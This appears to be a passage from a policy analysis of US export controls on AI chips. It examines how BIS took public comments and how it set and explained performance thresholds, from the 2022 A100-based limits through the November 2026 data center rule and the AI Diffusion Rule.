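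By a rough count, BIS pointed to a change in the regulations in about 20 of its 78 replies in the chip rule. Eight of those replies concerned just two drafting problems: how to calculate a chip's speed, and how to classify chips that fell under more than one entry. In most of the other replies, BIS explained the existing text, disagreed, or said it would keep the matter under review.

Late comments worked well on the two drafting problems. In October 2022, BIS defined its chip threshold partly in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Commenters objected that neither BIS nor the industry had a consistent definition of "operations", so two engineers could calculate different figures for the same chip. BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous. With help from one of its technical advisory committees, it replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP) and explained how to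 calculate it. In the same revision, BIS used the new measure to bring more chips under control.

The classification problem arose because the 2022 rule required a license for chips in 3A090 and for items listed anywhere else on the Commerce Control List that matched 3A090's performance. A powerful chip with encryption functions, for example, could belong under the encryption entry 5A002. A company's compliance software would find 5A002 and might miss the new license requirement. Commenters suggested either new classification numbers or an extra paragraph in the existing entries. BIS chose the second and added a ".z" paragraph to nine entries, so exporters could see from the code that the stricter controls applied.

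In April 2024, BIS clarified a license exception it had created in October 2023, which let companies ship some less powerful chips to China after notifying the agency in advance. In *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, BIS explained that computers and other products containing those chips also required advance notice. It said the clarifications answered questions from industry. Those questions came after the October rules came out, so companies again influenced the details only once the main text was settled.

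BIS also admitted a mistake in the 2022 rule, which had accidentally placed a national security control on technology for certain advanced computers. This created new license requirements for every country except Canada, although the preamble had discussed only a narrower control. A commenter noticed the mismatch, and BIS agreed that it "was not intended" and fixed it in October 2023. An expert reading a proposed rule could have found the error before any company had to comply with it.

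### Narrower equipment controls, but the same policy

Equipment makers won the most concrete relief. One commenter objected to 3B090.a.6, a control on tools that deposit a very thin layer of cobalt on a chip's metal wiring. BIS had meant to restrict only tools for making advanced chips, but the commenter explained that factories had used these tools for more than a decade to make older chips and that foreign suppliers also sold them. BIS agreed and dropped the control.

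BIS turned down two similar requests about neighboring controls. Each time, it wrote that it had "not adopted this commenter's recommendations" but "continues to study the controls", without explaining what was wrong with the commenter's technical argument. Under ordinary notice and comment, a court could ask why BIS accepted the argument for one tool and rejected it for another.

Comments could also make a control stricter. One commenter noticed that BIS had restricted equipment that plates cobalt with an electric current but had overlooked "electroless" plating, a chemical alternative that could serve the same purpose, and BIS added it. Comment periods let people who know how a factory works tell the government about gaps, as well as letting companies ask for relief.

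The largest dispute was over exports that would help China make its own chipmaking equipment. For these exports, the 2022 rule covered any item subject to US export rules, including ordinary materials that BIS did not list individually. Many commenters called this too broad. BIS agreed and limited the control to items on the Commerce Control List. It also excluded the production of masks, the patterned plates that factories use to print circuits. Finally, it gave US and allied companies temporary permission to keep using Chinese suppliers for parts.

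Comments led BIS to narrow the list of restricted goods, but it kept its aim of slowing China's equipment industry and refused to exempt equipment for making older chips. Commenters argued that such equipment was no threat, because China could generally buy it from abroad without a license. BIS answered that a Chinese equipment industry would eventually undermine the controls on advanced chip factories. In April 2024 it said that exporters therefore needed a license for parts that would ultimately go into Chinese-made chipmaking equipment when those parts first left the country, even if another company would assemble them into something else along the way.

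Some of BIS's replies were too short to resolve the issues raised. When a commenter challenged the legality of the 2022 rules on foreign-made products, BIS answered in one sentence that it "has determined that these changes are consistent with ECRA", without addressing the argument. Another reply did not match the rule. A commenter asked BIS to define a chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS replied that it was keeping the transfer rate test in 3A090, but the revised entry it described later in the same preamble used only TPP and performance density.

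One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy reasons for its existing controls on electronics and computers, or at least show them to the advisory committees. BIS called the request "somewhat outside the scope" of the rule, but said it tried to share the background with its committees, particularly in closed sessions, and had made every effort to publish the open-source information behind the new rules. Researchers, smaller companies and members of the public learn little from closed sessions about why BIS chose a particular control, though such sessions may be a sensible place to discuss sensitive evidence.

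### Requests for earlier consultation and more time

Several commenters objected to the procedure itself. They accepted that emergencies sometimes require fast action, but wanted BIS to consult industry first whenever it could. One said that BIS used to seek technical advice before publishing most rules and should do so again. Another, who had spoken to BIS soon after the October 2022 release, thought the agency had not been ready to explain the rule.

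BIS agreed that comments before a rule takes effect can "reduce unintended consequences". It said the danger in 2022 had required speed, and that it had used an interim rule because it expected some unintended effects. But it disputed the account of its past rulemaking. BIS had often published proposed rules during Export Control Reform, an earlier program that moved many items from the State Department's arms export rules to its own. Those items were already controlled, so waiting did little harm. Before that program, BIS wrote, it had published the vast majority of its rules in direct final or interim form.

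The October 2022 controls were already in force when BIS made later revisions to its chip rules, so that explanation weakens the case for skipping public comment on those revisions, except for chips that BIS was restricting for the first time.

Commenters also asked for a longer delay between publication and enforcement. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This is a good reason to reject six months, but BIS's summary of the comments doesn't specify how long a delay they requested, and BIS did not discuss whether 30 or 60 days would have caused the same harm.

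BIS delayed most provisions of the October 2023 rules by 30 days, which looked like a concession, but it did not continue the practice. The December 2024 rule took effect on the day of its release, although exporters had until the end of the month to comply with many provisions. In January 2025, BIS gave chip factories and packaging companies 15 days to comply with new due diligence requirements.

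The January 2025 rule also shows that companies can ask for clearer instructions and get a heavier burden. BIS said it was responding to a common request in comments since 2022 for more guidance on how to confirm that a chip fell below the thresholds. Factories had struggled with this because a chip designer could misdescribe its product, and contracts might prevent the factory from inspecting the design. The rule presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted and gave factories three ways to overcome that presumption. This test was easier to apply than the old advice to look for warning signs. But the request BIS cited was for guidance, not for a presumption that a license was needed, and companies could comment on the presumption only after it had become law.

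### Rules that BIS proposed first

BIS has sometimes taken comments before acting, including on technology with military uses. In May 2015 it proposed controls on tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", programs that can evade a computer's defenses. The proposal would have carried out a 2013 agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. Security researchers and technology companies warned that the wording would also restrict ordinary defensive work, such as testing a network for weaknesses or telling a foreign software maker about a flaw.

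BIS received close to 300 comments and did not put the proposal into force. The US government went back to the other Wassenaar members, who narrowed the agreed text in 2017 to protect vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks. BIS issued a revised version as an interim final rule in October 2021, to take effect after 90 days, and then postponed the effective date to March 2022. A final rule followed in May 2022.

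Here comments changed the policy itself and an international agreement before any American company had to comply. But almost seven years passed between the proposal and the first binding US control, a delay that officials would probably not accept for advanced AI chips. Most of the delay came from negotiating internationally and rewriting the rule, since the original comment period lasted only two months. The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of what early notice achieves, because far more people do security research than design or export advanced chips.

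A commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could avoid the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. In October 2023 BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. It asked the public how to address the problem, including whether to require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. The public had three months to comment. BIS relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lacks ECRA's exemption from public comment. BIS had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

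The third proposal, in September 2024, would have required companies to report to BIS every quarter on their most powerful AI models and largest computing clusters. BIS proposed the rule under the Defense Production Act, which separately requires public comment, and allowed 30 days for comments. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

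In both 2024 cases, BIS used a statute other than ECRA. This suggests that the statute mattered at least as much as the sensitivity of the subject, since customer checks and reports on AI models raise many of the same security concerns as chip exports. The outcomes also show why BIS might avoid issuing rules as proposals late in a presidency. Neither the cloud requirement nor the reporting requirement was binding when the administration changed. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued as an interim rule a week before the change, remained in the regulations until November 2026, although BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

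### The November 2026 rule

BIS returned to the cloud problem in November 2026, nearly four years after a commenter raised it. This time it used ECRA and restricted the chips in the data center. BIS announced the rule on November 15 and filed it for public inspection on November 16, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on publication on November 19, with comments due by January 19, 2027.

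The long history weakens any claim that the government had no time to propose the rule first. The case for immediate action is stronger for the new license requirement on chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where buyers could have stockpiled them during a comment period.

Data centers that already supplied large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries have a short transition period. To continue the service, they must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the effective date or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". Counted from November 19, the period ends on February 17, 2027, 29 days after comments close. A data center would therefore be unwise to wait for BIS's response to its comment before applying. To help companies facing this first deadline, BIS would have to read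 the comments, decide on any changes and publish them within those 29 days.

Morrison Foerster also wrote that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Such statements can matter even if BIS later changes the rule, because companies may have signed contracts based on a different understanding. If BIS had first issued a proposed rule, companies could have disputed its interpretation before it appeared in a binding one.

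BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It disclosed nothing this specific about drafting the October 2022 rule. The Treasury's role is surprising because in 2022 BIS described it as only an occasional member of the committee that decides on Entity List changes. BIS gave no reason for the arrangement in its announcement and did not say which office chose which provisions.

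The rule lists two contacts for general and technical questions, both of them BIS officials. BIS can pass an objection to the Treasury and the National Security Council, but the public may never learn how they answered it. The council's records are especially hard to obtain because a federal appeals court held in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996) that the council is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act.

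## How the chip performance thresholds were set and explained

Since 2022, BIS has issued six main sets of performance limits, covering single chips, memory, chips leaving a factory, and whole data centers. BIS has usually stated the purpose of a limit without showing how it reached the number. Several limits are very close to the specifications of chips already on sale, and Nvidia has repeatedly responded to new limits with products that fall just outside them.

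### How to calculate TPP and performance density

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. They do this faster when each number takes up fewer bits. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training large AI models in 2022, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A limit on operations alone would give two answers for the same chip. Total processing performance (TPP) avoids this by multiplying speed by bit length:

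TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chip makers count each step as two operations in their data sheets. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet figure by the bit length. For the A100, 312 × 16 and 624 × 8 both come to 4,992. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

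Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the multiplications and doubles the listed speed. TPP excludes sparsity, so these speeds must be halved before calculating TPP. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. Half of that is 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The area includes only processing dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in most advanced chips. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

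The table applies these formulas to seven Nvidia chips. The A800, H800 and H20 are versions for the Chinese market, and some of their specifications come from server sellers and press reports.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 300 | 900 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
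| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

TPP is a theoretical maximum, and real chips rarely reach it. It also leaves out the last two columns of the table. A processor has to wait if its memory or its links to other chips cannot deliver data fast enough, so two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently.

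### The 2022 limits and the A100

In October 2022, 3A090 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 in "bits x TOPS", which BIS later called TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. An A100 scored 4,992 under either name. The data-rate threshold made sense because training a large model can take thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results.

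In the preamble, BIS described at length how China could use advanced computing for weapons and surveillance. But where it introduced the new chip entry, it referred only to "specified high-performance ICs" (integrated circuits) and left the numbers to the legal text. Its military reasons support some limit on chip exports but don't explain why the limit should be 4,800. BIS estimated that the new license requirements would produce 1,600 more applications a year, so it presumably had some idea of which products and sales they would cover.

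The thresholds closely match the A100. Its score was 4 percent above the limit, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had also told investors on August 31, 2022 that the government now required licenses to send China the A100, the H100, and any future Nvidia chip that reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both processing and links. This is good evidence that officials based the thresholds on the A100.

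The A100 could be a sensible basis for a limit because it covered the chips that leading AI companies were then using, but its performance does not mark a point at which dangerous uses become possible. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the large language model it announced in 2020, on V100 chips, which score only 2,000. A Chinese company could still buy V100s under the 2022 limits and repeat that work. The controls made advanced training slower and more expensive, and BIS could have said how large an effect it wanted.

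The same rule set a separate threshold for supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. By Nvidia's specifications, about 1,500 H200s would reach the 64-bit threshold. The volume limit presumably separates one large machine from computers spread across a wide area, but BIS did not explain the speed or the volume when it presented the definition.

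### The A800 and H800

3A090 applied only to chips that reached both 2022 limits, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either one. In November 2022, a month after BIS released the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's processing power but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Its processing performance was more than three times the limit, but its slower links kept it outside 3A090.

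These changes did not make the chips much less useful for AI. In October 2023, BIS said it had learned that certain chips outside the original controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had put considerable effort into reducing the data that the chips needed to exchange, so the slower links were a handicap, but a skilled team could largely overcome it.

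A comment period before the rule took effect might have exposed this gap. It was visible in the text, and slowing the links was an obvious way around the rule because it left the processor unchanged. A university researcher or a competitor could have asked BIS for evidence that a chip with links running at 400 gigabytes per second was much worse for training than one with links running at 600.

The comments that BIS did receive make this less certain. In its October 2023 reply, BIS listed six topics under the heading for 3A090. Commenters asked how to count operations, measure the transfer rate, and treat programmable chips and routers, and how the entry related to an older control on computers. None of the topics concerned chips with fast processors and slow links, even though the comment period stayed open for almost three months after Nvidia announced the A800. Most commenters wanted to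 know how to classify products, and a company that hoped to sell an A800 had no reason to point out the gap.

BIS said it had learned of weaknesses in the controls from public comments, news and other open sources, and the intelligence community. It did not say which of these had revealed the problem with slower links.

Nvidia had early notice of the limits, which weakens the main argument against publishing a proposed rule, that it would have helped the company design around them sooner. In late August, the government informed Nvidia by letter that both processing and links counted, and roughly where the limits were. Nvidia later said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022. BIS therefore withheld the criteria from outside experts who might have criticized them, but not from the company with the most to gain from avoiding them.

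The letter also weakens the argument that Chinese buyers would have stockpiled chips during a comment period. Nvidia already needed licenses for the A100 and H100, so BIS could have kept that requirement while it took comments on a general rule. But companies that had not received such letters could still have sold similar chips.

A proposed rule would probably have exposed the gap, especially if BIS had asked directly whether the limit on links would work. It is harder to know whether BIS would have closed it. Officials may have overlooked that a chip like the A800 was possible, or they may have accepted it as a compromise that kept some Nvidia sales in China. BIS did not explain the 600-gigabyte limit in enough detail for an outsider to tell which.

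### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023, BIS removed the limit on links and divided chips into two groups:

- **3A090.a** covers the most powerful chips. A chip qualifies with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers less powerful chips. A chip qualifies with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

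BIS described 3A090.b chips as ones that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems. Exporters could send them to China under the license exception that required advance notice. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to review the notice and block the shipment.

The A800 and H800 fell under 3A090.a on TPP alone, because slower links no longer kept a chip outside the controls. BIS added performance density to stop another workaround, in which a buyer combines many small chips that each fall below the main TPP limit of 4,800. If a company divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only about 3,960 but would still fall under 3A090.a, because its performance density would remain 19.4. If the company divided the H100 into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,583, below the 1,600 cutoff, and would fall outside both groups. BIS evidently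 thought chips this small were not worth controlling, but it did not explain why it chose 1,600.

BIS said the wider controls were necessary to cover chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". This gives a reason to lower the threshold, but doesn't explain why BIS chose 2,400, 1,600 or 5.92. In its explanation of the new entry, BIS did not compare training times or costs for chips above and below those values.

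The 5.92 figure is particularly hard to explain. It is too precise to have been picked for convenience, so it probably came from a calculation. The A100's density of 6.04 is about 2 percent higher, which suggests that BIS may have used the A100 as a reference point again.

BIS said it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees to revise the control parameters of 3A090, so the committees' industry members may know more about how it chose these numbers.

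Companies continued to design products to fit within the limits. BIS had exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers, to keep the controls from gradually spreading to ordinary computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,285, above the limit. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,708. BIS had asked the public how to refine this exemption, but the limits were already in force, and Nvidia introduced the new card before the comment period closed.

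The H20 is the best-known chip that Nvidia designed for the 2023 limits. At 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 3A090.b limit of 2,400. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more can still fall under 3A090.b if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 avoids this because Nvidia spread its processing power over a die about as large as the H100's, which lowers its density to 2.9. The density limit was therefore effective against small, fast chips, but it gave companies an incentive to sell large chips with much of their processing power removed.

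The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, delivering about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350, but the rule did not measure memory speed. Because BIS had dropped the limit on links, Nvidia could also give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the A800's.

Fast memory is especially useful for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, because the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory. The H20 was much slower than an H100 for training but competitive for many kinds of inference. BIS had focused on training in 2023, and wrote in its heading for the new parameters that they were meant "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled". During a comment period, AI engineers could have said that this focus was too narrow. But inference attracted less attention in 2023 than it did later, so BIS might reasonably have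 rejected the advice.

The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 by sending Nvidia another letter. According to Nvidia, the new license requirement also applied to chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Officials had therefore returned to using interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped from the published rule 18 months earlier.

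### Limits on memory and transistor counts

BIS set its first limit specifically for AI memory in December 2024. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI chips need to supply their processors with data. It applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack or package.

An early HBM2 stack delivers 256 gigabytes per second from an area of about 92 square millimeters, for a density of 2.8. Newer stacks have considerably higher densities. A GDDR6 memory chip, the type found in many graphics cards, delivers about 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimeters, for a density of less than 0.4. The gap between the two technologies is wide enough that a limit of 1.5 or 2.5 would have covered nearly the same products as the limit of 2. The lack of a precise derivation therefore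 matters less here than for the limits on processors.

This control targeted China's ability to build its own AI chips. It covers HBM sold separately but not HBM already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, whose HBM far exceeds the limit, until the government's letter in April 2025.

The January 2025 rule on chip factories used transistor counts, which a factory can estimate by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its process, without relying on the designer's claims about speed. Under the rule, advanced processors made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below are presumed to fall under 3A090.a. One way to overcome the presumption is for the factory, or an approved packaging company, to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

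The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion, so the limit is well below Nvidia's main AI chips. But this margin does not guarantee that every smaller chip is below the performance limits. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the H100's efficiency would score about 5,900, above the 4,800 threshold. It would still need a license if its actual performance met the limits in 3A090. The transistor count is therefore best understood as a screening test that factories can apply themselves.

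BIS allowed for progress in ordinary electronics by scheduling increases in the transistor limit for chips without HBM, to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Such a schedule is unusual among the chip controls. The limits of 4,800 and 2,400 have none, although BIS acknowledged in 2023 that such parameters "over time may need to be reevaluated".

The transistor test became less useful to designers in places that face a license requirement for AI chips in November 2026, when BIS reduced the number of ways they could overcome the presumption. BIS said this would give the government "critical oversight" of companies that try to use advanced factories in third countries.

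### The January 2026 limits and the H200

In January 2026, BIS set limits to determine which restricted chips could receive case-by-case review, whereas its earlier limits had determined which chips to restrict. To qualify for this review, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 was well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

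AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, is much closer to the limits. AMD lists its speed as 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,918, or 0.4 percent below the limit. Its memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second is about 8 percent below the bandwidth limit. If BIS had wanted to admit only the H200, it could have set the TPP limit at 16,000. The 21,000 limit makes most sense as a round number just above the MI325X's TPP.

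The limits also exclude the next generation of chips. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, far exceeds both. BIS may have had a reasonable policy of allowing sales of older chips while keeping newer ones under a presumption of denial. It could have stated this policy openly, since the chips' specifications were already public and doing so would have revealed no intelligence.

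The change is difficult to reconcile with BIS's 2023 description of the most powerful data center chips as those "of the greatest national security and foreign policy concern". The H200 scores more than three times the limit for that group. In the Federal Register preamble, BIS did not explain why such chips had become less dangerous or why its earlier assessment had been wrong. It wrote that the change would help ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, which is a reason to support American companies but explains little about the risk from a particular chip.

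BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the conditions it attached were partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. One condition limits a chip's sales to China and Macau, measured in total processing power, to half its sales to US customers since launch. This limit is meant to keep the United States ahead, whereas the earlier ones were meant to keep certain chips out of China. BIS did not explain why it chose 50 percent.

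The cap also prevents companies from repeating the strategy behind the A800 and H20, which were designed to fit the rules. Because the cap is half of a chip's US sales, a chip made only for China would have a limit of zero. The rule's summary restricts the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, although the legal text does not repeat that date. An independent US laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications, and the exporter must explain any changes to the model since its launch.

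BIS now counts bandwidth from all of a chip's main memory toward the memory limit, whether that memory sits in the same package or nearby, so a company cannot avoid the limit by moving memory chips elsewhere on the board. Applicants must also report the speed of a chip's links, although the rule sets no maximum for it.

### The data center limit of November 2026

The November 2026 limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to the computing power that a data center supplies to companies based in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed places. It equals about 758 H200s or 333 of the newer B200s.

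BIS's stated reason was that the rule would prevent the use of controlled chips "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. This explanation is weaker for running models than for training them. A single server with eight H200s has enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3, so a Chinese company could run many copies of such a model while staying far below the limit of 758 chips. The limit can restrict how many people the company serves, but it cannot stop the company from running the model.

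The explanation works better for training. The cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3 would score about 32 million TPP, almost three times the limit. The company reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At that rate, 758 H200s would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to do the same work. The limit would therefore slow the training of a model on DeepSeek-V3's scale but not prevent it. Developers of the most advanced models now use far more computing power, and a company limited to 758 chips would struggle to compete with them.

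TPP measures how much computing a customer can use at one time, so the limit does not restrict how much the customer uses over a year. A limit on total computing would fit the concern about training more closely, but it would be harder for exporters to apply because they would have to predict how long a customer would keep its chips busy.

An exception in BIS's earlier AI Diffusion Rule allowed a buyer outside China and other embargoed countries to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H200s. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS said shipments under the exception did not pose "significant national security risks". The November 2026 limit is less than half as high. A stricter limit for companies based in China is understandable, but the difference shows that BIS's judgment about how much computing is safe depends heavily on who is using it.

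The controls also depend on how chips are used. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers, because these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". Because a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, a data center has to know what its customers are doing with the chips to apply the exemption. That is harder to verify than the number or speed of the chips.

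Data center operators may now design their services around the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips. The 12,000,000 limit applies to one data center or to a group of linked ones, which share resources and operate as a unit. Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count the sites together, and whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest. A company could put 700 H200s in each of two unlinked buildings and stay below the limit in both. Training one model across both buildings would be difficult without the kind of connection that makes them "linked", but a customer could easily use them for separate projects.

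Before the rule took effect, engineers who run large data centers could have told BIS how practical this would be. BIS worked with its advisory committees on the chip parameters in 2023, but its announcement of the November 2026 rule mentions no such consultation. The decision to have the Treasury and the National Security Council write the rule surprised at least one specialist. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

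## The AI Diffusion Rule from issue to rescission

BIS issued its most ambitious limits, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule capped how much AI computing power most countries could buy and, for the first time, controlled the export of AI models themselves. Four months later, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Under section 1762, neither administration had to consult the public before acting.

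### Country tiers and chip quotas

Before January 2025, exporters needed a license for the most powerful AI chips (3A090.a) mainly when shipping to China and other countries that BIS considered risky. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this requirement to every country, then eased it for some, which produced three tiers.

| Destination | Most powerful AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
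|---|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | License exception for companies based in these places | License exception for companies based in these places |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a quota, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| Macau and Country Group D:5, including China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Each country in the middle tier could receive 790,000,000 TPP of chips in total from 2025 through 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota equals about 49,900 H100s. BIS could double the quota for a country whose government promised to protect the chips, but it had listed no such countries when the rule came out.

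Companies could also get chips outside the country quota. A license exception covered small orders. For larger ones, a company could apply to become a "validated end user", which meant BIS had approved its data centers in advance. A company based in a partner country could build data centers in most of the world under one approval. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the partner countries and the United States, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies based outside the partner countries and the United States needed a separate approval for each country, with a limit that rose over time.

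| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single validated company could have more than six times the ordinary quota of the country it operated in. BIS wrote that it wanted the quotas to encourage companies to accept its security conditions, and this difference gave companies a strong reason to accept them.

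A validated data center had to meet the federal government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services and pass an independent audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to check whether staff had worked for the government or military of an embargoed country, and stop depending on advanced chips from companies based in such a country. Companies that applied for a single country also had to describe how they would prove that the chips had stayed there. BIS suggested doing this by measuring how long signals took to reach secure servers nearby.

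### The reasons for the quotas and the country list

BIS explained the limits for validated companies more fully than most of its earlier chip thresholds. It wrote that they represented clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size that developers would need to train the most advanced models. Outsiders can partly check this claim against the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI announced in September 2024, which was then among the largest in the world. BIS's schedule let a validated company reach that size in the last quarter of 2025, roughly a year later.

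BIS says in the preamble that it based the figures on "an extensive analysis" of how large clusters were and how fast they would grow, but it did not include the analysis. Every figure in the schedule is a multiple of 15,825, which is almost exactly the TPP of one H100, so officials seem to have chosen round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. The limit rises by 170 percent between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, then by only 19 percent in 2027. Without the analysis, it is unclear whether BIS expected clusters to grow more slowly by then or was being cautious about a distant year.

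BIS said the country quota would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier" while protecting the United States from the most serious threats, but it did not show how it calculated the amount. Every country in the middle tier received the same quota, so India had the same quota as Luxembourg. A uniform quota is easy to administer and spares officials from publicly ranking dozens of governments, but BIS gave neither reason. It also did not explain the 75, 7 and 50 percent limits on where companies could put their computing power.

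BIS chose countries for the list where the government had taken measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted, and where companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies. It did not publish an assessment of any country against these two criteria. The list included 10 of the European Union's 27 members. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, fell into the middle tier, although all 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of sensitive technology. Each member enforces that regulation itself, so officials may have had good reasons to treat them differently. But the Polish government could not learn from the preamble which criterion it had failed or how to meet it.

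BIS had a reason to look beyond China. It cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips in countries without controls. These reports support a license requirement in the countries where the purchases happened, which BIS did not name, but they are weaker support for a quota in well over a hundred countries.

### The 10^26 threshold for model weights

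The rule added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A single country's quota of 49,900 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would take about two months to perform that many operations. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad on chips subject to US rules. It did not restrict the use of a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

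BIS argued that someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities permanently, can remove its safeguards more easily and can copy it without limit. BIS therefore wanted to control the weights of the most dangerous models. To identify them, it chose the amount of computing used in training as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research that larger training runs generally produce better models.

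BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, a lower threshold would have been ineffective because developers had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Second, technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, which BIS equated with 10^26 operations, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security.

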